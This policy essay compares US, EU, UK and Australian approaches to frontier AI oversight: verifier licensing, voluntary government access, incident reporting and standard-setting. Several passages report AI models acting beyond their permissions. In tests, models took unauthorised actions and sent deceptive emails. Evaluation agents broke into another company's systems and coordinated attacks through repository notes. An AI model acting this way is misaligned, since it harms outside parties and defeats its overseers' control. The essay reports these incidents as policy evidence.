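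Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, replied that states can test different approaches and respond to new risks. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told the same panel as Schruers. By that reasoning, a ban with no end date is worse, even if it covers less.

Another problem is that the ban on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. Verification would take longer still. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. If the first verifier got its licence six months later, the largest developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire one, and the first regular report might not arrive until mid-2029. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty to hire a verifier would never begin. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned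 of such a gap in another federal proposal, which would have displaced state law before certified assessors existed.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft based on a framework the company published in June. The bill shares much with the FRONTIER Act, including published safety plans, incident reports and outside evaluation, but it gives officials less control over the evaluators.

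| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that need an outside evaluator | The "very large" tier; yearly audits for the "large" tier | Under the June framework, those that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Evaluators' legal position | Licensed, after officials approve their plans | Registered with the Commerce Department |
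| Who pays | The developer hires the verifier; officials write the conflict-of-interest rules | The developer may pay, if the amount does not depend on the result |
| Urgent danger | Verifier refers it within 72 hours of reaching its conclusion | Evaluator reports it within 72 hours of completing the assessment |
| State laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Overrides rules in the same three areas, and more according to critics |

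Anthropic's framework is stricter on coverage in one respect, because it would require an outside evaluator for a developer with heavy research spending and no revenue. The FRONTIER Act would leave that developer in the bottom tier. Anthropic's draft also protects whistleblowers, which the FRONTIER Act does not.

The two 72-hour deadlines start at different times. Suppose Tallis begins a six-week assessment and confirms in the first week that Harrow's model is about to cause a disaster. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have three days from then to refer the matter. Under Anthropic's draft, as described in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story published by CNA, the three days would start only when the assessment was complete, five weeks later. Tallis could report sooner, but its client might prefer that it wait.

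Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's leaked draft bill "pretty reasonable" and said the company had done more than other frontier developers, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, especially on emergency powers and the government's authority to write detailed rules, but preferred it for specifying that auditors work on a continuing basis and for giving them better access to information. The lack of licensing surprised him most. Without licences, he argued, auditors will compete to offer AI companies "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

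Others were harsher. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer, said the draft would protect the public less than existing law does, partly because it would stop states from suspending dangerous models. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on frontier AI, said the draft was weaker than Anthropic's own June framework and, in places, weaker than existing state law. That framework opposed preemption unless federal rules matched or exceeded its strongest measures. Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the full text, suspected that Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

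Bullock offered a more sympathetic explanation. Even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit broad powers to write rules or shut down models, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them. Anthropic had reason to worry, since the administration's export controls had forced it to withdraw two models in June. This argument helps explain the limits on rulemaking and emergency powers, but it is less convincing on licensing, because Congress could protect verifiers from political pressure by listing the grounds for revocation and allowing appeals in court.

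Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reported that an Anthropic spokesperson told AFP the draft would let the federal government "block or deter dangerous deployments". The spokesperson said it would also require developers to test their models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and run a strong security programme. Yeni Şafak said the draft's position on state law contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The draft and the statement are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong federal law, which its critics deny.

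### Would a verifier be too lenient?

Both texts let developers choose who checks them. Suppose a developer, Harrow, can hire either Tallis, a verifier that spends forty hours trying to break the safeguards, or a cheaper rival that stops after four and is less likely to find anything. Harrow is the customer and may want the easier test, so competition between verifiers may not produce better tests as intended. Keith reports that Utah lawmakers are considering the same conflict of interest as they decide whether to make audits compulsory.

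The problem is worse in a small market. Few companies would count as very large, so losing Harrow might cost Tallis a third of its income. The government might also hesitate to revoke Tallis's licence if no other verifier had the staff to take over its clients.

Anthropic's draft bars the most obvious form of bribery, payment that depends on the result. Tallis would still know that Harrow could hire somebody else next year. The FRONTIER Act bans result-based payment for yearly auditors, and bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. It leaves such rules for licensed verifiers to the under secretary, who must require verifiers to disclose their funding and check their own staff for conflicts of interest.

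Its other safeguards are stronger. The verifier's senior partner must certify each report, the government sees the report as soon as Harrow does, and officials can order a repeat assessment, apparently from a different verifier. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry.

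However, the FRONTIER Act would shield verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. If Tallis carelessly approved Harrow's model and the model then poisoned a town's water, the victims could sue Tallis only over deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The shield has a practical reason, since few small firms could get insurance against a billion-dollar disaster. But it removes one of the main deterrents to carelessness, and the bill sets no fine for verifiers to replace it, so their main fear would be losing their licence.

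That threat depends on officials noticing bad work. In Hadfield and Clark's banking example, the government can count how many people get credit each year. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier and a careful one could both go ten years without a disaster among their clients. To tell them apart, officials would have to repeat some of the tests, which would require a laboratory like the AI centre's. Officials could also assign verifiers to developers and pay the verifiers from a common fund, so that Harrow could neither choose nor dismiss Tallis. Neither text provides for this. How much that omission matters depends partly on how well company-paid auditors have performed in other industries.

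### Where the proposals stand

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan recorded no further action as of September. Obernolte told Saxena that month that he hoped for a hearing in November. Like H.R. 9363, the bill will lapse if it has not become law by 3 January 2027.

Trahan outlined a stronger version in her summary of 19 November. It would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does, according to Broadband Breakfast. It would also expand verification, create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Fathom requested a very similar power to order corrections in July. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that developers would face disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build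 new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November.

The new approach to state law would end the gap before federal verification begins. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". For example, a state might give developers longer to report incidents but cover many more kinds of incident, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

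Anthropic's draft was still a private proposal in early November, when Baker Botts described it as one of several competing for Congress's attention. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International.

At the panel on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC did not expect one either. If they are right, Illinois may start requiring audits in 2028 before any federal verifier has a licence.

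## Does voluntary access give government enough information?

Any of the four models will fail if nobody in government hears about Harrow's overnight attack in time. AI developers have voluntarily told governments a good deal. In December 2026, for example, two of them disclosed that they had reported a discovery affecting the security of the whole internet. The case for legal powers therefore rests on what developers leave out, which is hard for outsiders to measure.

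### What government needs to know

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sorted the duties that governments were placing on frontier developers into four groups: giving notice before a large training run, describing their security, reporting large data centres and foreign cloud computing jobs, and sharing safety test results. Since then, AI agents have broken into other companies' systems during testing. A government would now also want to know about incidents and how developers use unreleased models internally. The table pairs each kind of information with the mildest legal tool likely to produce it.

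| What government needs to know | Mildest tool likely to work | When it needs something stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities before release | Access agreement | The developer refuses, or offers too little time |
| Strength of safeguards | Access agreement | The developer changes the safeguards after the test, so officials need documents on the released version |
| Internal use | Standing report | Managers leave something out, and only a protected whistleblower can reveal it |
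| Security of the model's weights | Inspection | The inspectors find a weakness and the developer will not fix it |
| Incidents | Standing report with a deadline | Officials doubt the company's account and need its logs |
| Training plans | Standing report before training starts | Officials suspect an undeclared training run and need data-centre records |

A voluntary agreement suits testing because the developer gets expert advice in return. It is less useful for learning facts that the institute does not know to ask about. If Harrow has agreed to hand over its model next month, the agreement does not necessarily require Harrow to report what the model did last night. A request for documents has a similar limit, because it works only once officials have some idea of what to look for. A standing reporting requirement avoids this problem by making the developer send information at fixed intervals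 or whenever a defined event occurs.

Security is hard to check through either agreements or reports, because a written policy does not show whether staff follow it. Belfield cited a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND and reported that by September 2024 no company had reached the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee from stealing a model.

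Training plans matter because the early stages of a model's life are the easiest to monitor. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. An official can find a building with 100,000 chips much more easily than a copied model running on a few. Belfield describes how an auditor could check for undeclared training runs without reading a company's work. The auditor sends coded challenges to random chips, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported run.

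A reporting rule based on a fixed compute threshold would soon be outdated, though. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one would need about 3 × 10^25 next year on the low estimate and under 2 × 10^24 on the high one. Barnett also concedes that comprehensive monitoring of training is less useful to a government that accepts lower assurance, for instance by relying mainly on companies' own safety reports.

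### What the institutes have obtained

Voluntary access has deepened since 2024, when testers at the British institute could usually only send prompts to a model. In May 2026 CAISI, as the American centre was then known, announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. It said developers frequently gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that its agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements that month. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the centre since 2024, had renegotiated theirs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

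The British institute has had deep access too. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access and with key cyber safeguards turned off. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The tests were badly contained, but they produced evidence that the institute could not have got from a model with all its safeguards on.

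However, three of the four leading developers had not given the British institute early access by May 2024, and in 2026 the US government delayed the institute's access to some models. A count of 40 completed evaluations excludes any that a developer refused or cut short. Neither government regularly publishes a list of what it asked for and what it received. Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American frontier laboratory had joined the scheme, but the five it named did not include Meta. Nolan reports that in August Meta became the third big developer to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing.

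These break-ins reveal a more serious gap than the missing signature. OpenAI's researchers traced the July attack on Hugging Face to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model got stuck on security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents came to use these notes as a kind of message board, where they shared partial attacks and assigned work. An institute that waited for a finished model would have missed all of this. To learn of it in May, the government would have needed a report on internal use or a tip from an engineer.

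Voluntary disclosure can give government too little information. The best direct evidence is that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered did not satisfy the EU's AI Office, even after the incidents were public.

### The reporting rule of 2023

The United States has already tried compulsory reporting. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the Defense Production Act, an existing law on industry and national security, to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs, their security and the results of their safety tests. Belfield gives the threshold for reporting, which the order helped to establish, as 10^26 operations. Before such rules, Belfield observes, governments learned of a new frontier model when the company announced it or chose to tell them earlier.

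The rule lasted less than fifteen months before the Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office in January 2025 (Lewis Brisbois, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, 2026). The episode shows that a president can create a reporting duty from an old statute and that the next president can end it in a day, but it was too short to show whether compulsory reports would have caught something that agreements missed.

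### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 the same administration issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. Section 3 cannot be used to create a compulsory licence or any other approval requirement for new models.

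If Harrow planned to give trusted partners its model two weeks before the public, the government's access would begin at most 44 days before public release. Harrow's engineers made their discovery 60 days before release, so the company could keep the discovery to itself for 16 days while cooperating fully. Harrow could also decline to take part. Because the test measures only cyber capabilities, a model whose main danger was its knowledge of biology might never qualify.

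Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official saying that a document need not go to everyone just because it is unclassified. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

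Nolan's sources described some of its terms. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, but apparently doesn't clearly define either the abilities or the risks. It seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. During the review, which could last up to 30 days, the company would hold the model in a secure environment and limit its own employees' access, but it may already have used the model internally for months.

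Publishing the threshold would tell hostile states which abilities the government fears and could help developers train a model to score just below it. But outsiders cannot check a secret threshold for mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises letting the NSA both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. The article proposes that publicly funded research centres with security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, and using them would keep the classified material secret.

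A later agreement produces information mainly for the companies themselves. In late September the president and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord lets each board decide whether to tell the government about a bad audit.

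### Incident reporting in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures somebody. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, except in a test designed to provoke deception. Harrow's discovery fits none of these. The summer's break-ins injured nobody, so they would probably count only as cases of deception, if at all. Another provision is more useful for Harrow's case. It requires large developers to send the state summaries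 of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but its duties do not begin until January 2027. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from the state's publications how many reports developers have filed, if any.

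Congress is considering a voluntary counterpart. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have NIST collect reports of AI flaws and failures in a national database. Such a scheme could gather reports of small faults from people who would never meet a legal definition of a frontier developer. It would provide little information about a fault that only Harrow knows about and has a commercial reason to hide.

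### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography", after each had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), they had "promptly reported" these to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Three days before the statement, the government had used the findings, without explaining them, to urge a faster move to newer cryptographic standards. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

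This is the strongest example so far of voluntary sharing. Two rival companies told the government about a finding of great value to spies and criminals before the public knew, and officials were able to warn the owners of vulnerable systems. No statute on frontier AI required the companies to do this. A compulsory system might have done no better, since a legislator listing reportable events two years earlier could easily have left out new mathematics.

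But the companies had little to lose by reporting. The weaknesses lay in mathematics that everyone uses, including the two companies, and reporting them did not threaten either company's model sales, whereas a report by Harrow would threaten its own. The public also hears only of the discoveries that companies choose to disclose, so a third developer could have found the same weaknesses and kept quiet.

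The companies also decided most of what happened next. They are withholding their methods and the dates of their discoveries, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. There are good security reasons for that, but it means nobody outside can check whether "promptly" meant two days or two months for either company.

The companies also seem to have kept control over whether the research continued. AFP cited a New York Times report that the NSA had asked them to suspend it. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, drawing on the Financial Times, described a narrower request to confine the work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. But they argued that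 slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and AFP took this to mean that the tests were continuing. The companies may well be right about adversaries, but under a voluntary arrangement they did not have to persuade anyone.

In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published improved attacks on two other cryptographic algorithms, explaining in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that neither affected systems in use. Publishing in July and withholding in December both look sensible. But in each case the company was the first to judge how dangerous its own finding was, and a less careful developer could judge badly.

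### Promising secrecy and being able to act

Institutes promise confidentiality to encourage developers to talk, but the promise can stop the government from using what it learns. How much the government gives up depends on what the developer wants protected. Harrow may want to keep its trade secrets from rivals, avoid a fine or prevent a delay to its release. The government can protect trade secrets with little harm to the public. Waiving fines, as aviation's confidential reporting system does for many honest mistakes, weakens deterrence somewhat but may bring in reports that nobody would otherwise file. The public loses most when the government promises not to delay the release, and H.R. 9363's ban on regulatory use could amount to such a promise.

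Executive Order 14409 makes the government's access subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements", among others. The framework with the details is secret, so the public cannot tell whether officials who find a danger may tell another agency or act on it themselves. A legislature could publish these rules while keeping the test results secret.

Too little protection can also cause problems, as June's short-lived export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggest. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, but had not given it detailed written support for this concern. The government did not publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*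 (2026) noted.

A developer that finds a similar flaw might conclude from this that reporting it could cost weeks of sales, and that officials might publish no reasons for the developer to contest. A statute that set out when officials could restrict a model, what evidence they would need and how developers could appeal might make companies more willing to report flaws than a voluntary scheme run by a government that also holds vague powers. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility weakens the assumption that legal powers always make developers less frank.

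Secrecy can protect officials as well. In October 2024, NIST and the company Humane Intelligence ran a two-day exercise in which about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the report on the exercise. People familiar with the matter told Wired that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Company representatives attended the exercise, so some developers could learn from it even though their customers could not.

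A law could set a different period of secrecy for each kind of fact. In Harrow's case, the design of the model would stay secret indefinitely, and the method of attack would stay secret until water companies had repaired their software. The regulator would hear at once that the model had the ability, and the public would hear by release day. Harrow would know all this before its engineer called. It would still be less willing to call than if the institute promised total secrecy, but it would have less reason to fear a leak of facts that should stay secret.

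### Australia's existing security powers

A government can use AI reports without creating a new regulator. In April 2026, the charity Good Ancestors suggested that Australia link them to powers in its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. The government was consulting on amendments to the Act. One would let a minister restrict a risky vendor, product or service across a whole class of infrastructure, such as every electricity company. Another would replace the formal security assessment required for a separate ministerial power with a more flexible requirement to obtain and consider advice.

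Good Ancestors' *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) supports both changes but argues that the government lacks the facts the minister would need to use the vendor power well against AI. It recommends requiring frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and each model's capabilities, limitations and test results. It also recommends a system for reporting AI incidents and near misses, which could begin as a voluntary scheme in an existing agency and become compulsory later.

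Until disclosure is compulsory, the charity would use pressure from AI buyers to obtain it. Infrastructure companies already must manage supply chain risks, and they would treat a model without a detailed safety document as almost certainly too risky to install. This could work on a foreign developer that Australia could not easily inspect, because the developer would lose customers if it did not disclose. It would also get each report to someone who can act on it, which the American framework does not clearly do.

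The vendor power covers only AI that infrastructure companies buy, so it would not stop a hacker from using Harrow's model against a water plant. The incident reports would help more against that danger, because they could give the plant time to repair its software.

### What would settle the question

The institutes could start by publishing a record of their access. For each developer, the record would list how many models the institute asked to test, how many it received, how long before release it received them and which safeguards had been removed. Refusals could appear as totals if naming a company would end its cooperation. If developers almost never refused and usually gave the testers enough time, compulsory access to finished models would be a low priority.

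Such a record would not include information the institutes never thought to ask for. To find these omissions, a legislature could let an auditor inspect a random sample of developers' internal records each year and compare them with what the companies had volunteered. For every serious finding, the auditor would note when the company's staff learned of it and when the government did. If the auditor found no important omissions over two or three years, supporters of voluntary access would have strong evidence for the first time. If the omissions were mostly about internal use, legislators could require reports on that subject and leave testing to voluntary agreements.

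California's first summary will provide a weaker check in 2027. If it shows no incidents in a year when break-ins were publicised, that would suggest that the state's definition is too narrow or that developers are not complying. The state would have to ask for documents to find out which.

Existing evidence suggests that voluntary access works better for some kinds of information than for others. Agreements have given the American and British institutes useful access to models, including some with their safeguards off. The institutes have learned much less about what developers do with a model in the months before they are ready to show it to anyone. A legislature that wanted to act before the audits were complete could start by requiring developers to report dangerous abilities found during internal use, protecting employees who report an omission, and creating a power to demand the records.

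## Who should write the standards?

Once officials know that Harrow's model can attack a water plant, somebody has to write down what a developer with such a model must do. This work, loosely called "policy development", covers four activities, and each needs a different kind of authority.

### Advice, guidance, codes and binding rules

An institute that advises ministers explains what a finding means and what the government could do about it. Ministers can ignore the advice, so an adviser needs expertise but no legal power. Voluntary guidance describes good practice for companies, which can also ignore it. A code with legal backing is optional too, but a company that follows it can use this to show a regulator that it is obeying the law. Binding rules apply to a company whether or not it agrees to them.

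If the forty-hour trial of Harrow's safeguards is only recommended in guidance, Harrow can run a four-hour trial and risk some embarrassment. Under a code, it can still run the shorter trial but has to persuade the regulator that four hours is enough. Under a binding rule, the shorter trial is illegal.

| Activity | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising political leaders | Technology department, with evidence from the institute | White House science and security staff, with evidence from the Commerce Department's centre | Commission staff, including the AI Office |
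| Voluntary guidance | Technology department | NIST | Commission, in guidelines on what the law means |
| Code with legal cover | None for frontier AI | None for frontier AI in federal law | Independent experts draft it; the Commission and member states' representatives approve it |
| Binding rules | Parliament, and ministers if it empowers them; none yet for frontier AI | Congress, and agencies if it empowers them; no general frontier AI law yet, though some states have one | The European Parliament and member states, with details from the Commission |

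The British division of work dates from the institute's first week. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute would take over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. The taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in the public sector, stayed in the technology department "as policy functions". The department had also just published its own voluntary guidance listing nine safety practices, from testing models to protecting their weights.

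In the United States, Congress ordered NIST to write an AI risk management framework, which NIST finished in 2023. Companies do not have to use it. A House task force said the framework was "not a standards document" because it set only a theoretical baseline. A bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu would make the framework mandatory for federal agencies, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*.

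By October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds were urging the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. Cantwell had previously sponsored the Senate bill for voluntary standards.

### How the EU wrote its code of practice

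The EU has gone furthest with a code that gives legal cover. The AI Act says little about how developers should assess and reduce systemic risks, so the EU left much of the detail to a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it produced in five steps:

1. The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and invited developers, researchers, civil society groups and others to take part. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session in September 2024. Outlook Business (2025) put the number of experts at 13.
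2. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and collected comments on each.
3. They delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter matters only to developers of the most advanced models.
4. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.
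5. Companies signed it, and the legal duties behind it took effect on 2 August.

The experts wrote the text, but the Commission could have refused to approve it. The Act also let the Commission write common rules itself if the code came too late or was inadequate. This gave developers a reason to help finish a code they could accept.

About 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). TechInformed noted that the first list included no Chinese companies. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole code, and Meta was not among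 them. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter.

### What signing changes

The AI Act binds every developer it covers, whether or not the developer signs the code of practice. A company that signs, such as OpenAI, can point to its compliance with the code to show that it is meeting its duties. Meta, which did not sign, has to show by other means that its methods are adequate. xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright, because it did not sign those chapters.

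*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Under the Act, the Commission must consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine, but signing gives no immunity. The code is also weaker than an official European standard, which creates a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the law presumes a company has complied if it meets the standard.

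The code still affects companies that refuse to sign it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that the Commission also draws on the code when it judges the methods non-signatories choose instead. Meta has refused to sign for more than a year, so the US administration went too far when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but companies can never entirely ignore the standard their regulator prefers. The consequences of refusing are still unclear, because the Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026.

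The writing continued after the signing, in a taskforce of signatories that the AI Office chairs. At the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, the Office discussed "marginal risk" clauses, under which a company counts only the danger its model adds to what is already available. If a rival had released an equally dangerous model, Harrow could use such a clause to argue that its own added little. The Office said companies could rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. This interpretation could matter as much to Harrow as a new article in the Act, yet it came from a meeting between a regulator and the companies it regulates. The Office published a report of the meeting two weeks later.

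### One requirement written two ways

Whoever writes a standard has to decide how specific to make it. A principle states an aim and leaves the method to the company, while a rule prescribes the method. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, treat these as two ends of a spectrum and use the testing of models as one of their examples. Here is that requirement at each end, with Harrow's figures filling in the rule:

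- **As a principle:** a developer must use adequate methods to test the properties of its models.
- **As a rule:** before release, a developer must run ten simulated attacks on a water plant. If more than two succeed, the safeguards must hold for forty hours against five skilled testers.

Harrow's lawyers would prefer the rule in one respect, because they could tell in advance whether the company had complied. An inspector could also check compliance cheaply. But if hackers developed a tool that did forty hours of skilled work in one, Harrow could still pass the outdated trial. Rules also encourage companies to focus on passing the test. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests.

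Under the principle, the regulator could tell Harrow at once that its old method was no longer adequate. But Harrow could reply that four hours had always been adequate, and the regulator would need experts to argue the point in every case. Principles therefore save the legislature work but require a more capable regulator.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and quickly building regulators' expertise. Rules would follow as good practice became clear. Schuett and colleagues would still make some requirements specific from the start. A reporting duty can be detailed because governments already know roughly what information they want from developers, and developers have commercial reasons to withhold it.

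The choice of author depends on four considerations:

- **Expertise and information:** the author should understand the models and have access to the facts.
- **Speed:** if a requirement needs frequent changes, somebody who can change it quickly should write it. Legislatures are usually slowest, but standards bodies that need consensus can be slow too.
- **Incentives:** a standards body that industry dominates may neglect harm to outsiders, while a regulator may care only about avoiding accidents and overlook the cost to innovation.
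- **Oversight:** a higher body should delegate only if it can supervise the work or take it back.

These considerations led Schuett and colleagues to leave the details of testing to developers and keep even voluntary standards abstract. Finding out everything a model can do takes skill and inside knowledge, and in 2024 the companies had far more of both than any government. That assumption is weaker now because the British and American institutes have since tested unreleased models with their safeguards off, so they could write a more detailed testing method than in 2024. Regulators have not necessarily caught up, which strengthens the case for an institute to write the technical parts of a standard.

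The European code leaves companies much of the discretion, and GovAI found that developers' evaluations of biological risk were hard to compare because they used different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies' own judgements shape a model's safety profile, including what "safe" means and when to stop testing. The law does not require companies to disclose these judgements as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices that would make companies reveal them without dictating what they choose. Harrow would have to disclose that it stopped its trial after four hours and explain why. Disclosure alone would not force it to continue the trial, but a regulator could compare Harrow's choice with its rivals' before writing a rule.

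The code is becoming more specific in places. Commitment 8 covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and its first measure requires companies to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns that measure into a detailed checklist, drawing partly on practice in other safety-critical industries. Detailed rules on management are likely to come sooner than detailed rules on testing, because other industries have long experience of assigning responsibility for risk but no experience of testing whether a model can attack a water plant.

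### Who may decide that a risk is acceptable?

In August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed five tests for a British AI bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). They include who decides what "safe AI" means, how the government could know whether a system is safe to deploy, and what powers of intervention regulators would have. The British MPs' later plan addresses the questions about authority by letting ministers decide what risk is acceptable and giving a regulator the powers to intervene. How the government could know that a system is safe depends on what tests can prove.

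Companies now make most of these decisions. At the Seoul summit in 2024 they promised to define the risks they would find intolerable, and signatories to the European code set and justify their own criteria for accepting a risk. Companies know their models best, and somebody has to set limits while governments have none. But Harrow would collect the revenue from its model while a town it has never dealt with bore much of the danger. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that regulators have better incentives and more legitimacy to set the limits, and that companies should set them only if regulators do not.

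A regulator can apply the same limit to every company and does not need Harrow's goodwill to win an election. But few voters could name its director, and a body that is blamed for disasters but gets no credit for useful products may set the limit too low. Elected politicians can weigh safety against jobs, medical research and national security, and voters can remove them. But politicians may want Harrow's investment, and if they write only a vague test into law, they leave the decision to others. The FRONTIER Act's test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, would leave much of that decision to a private verifier.

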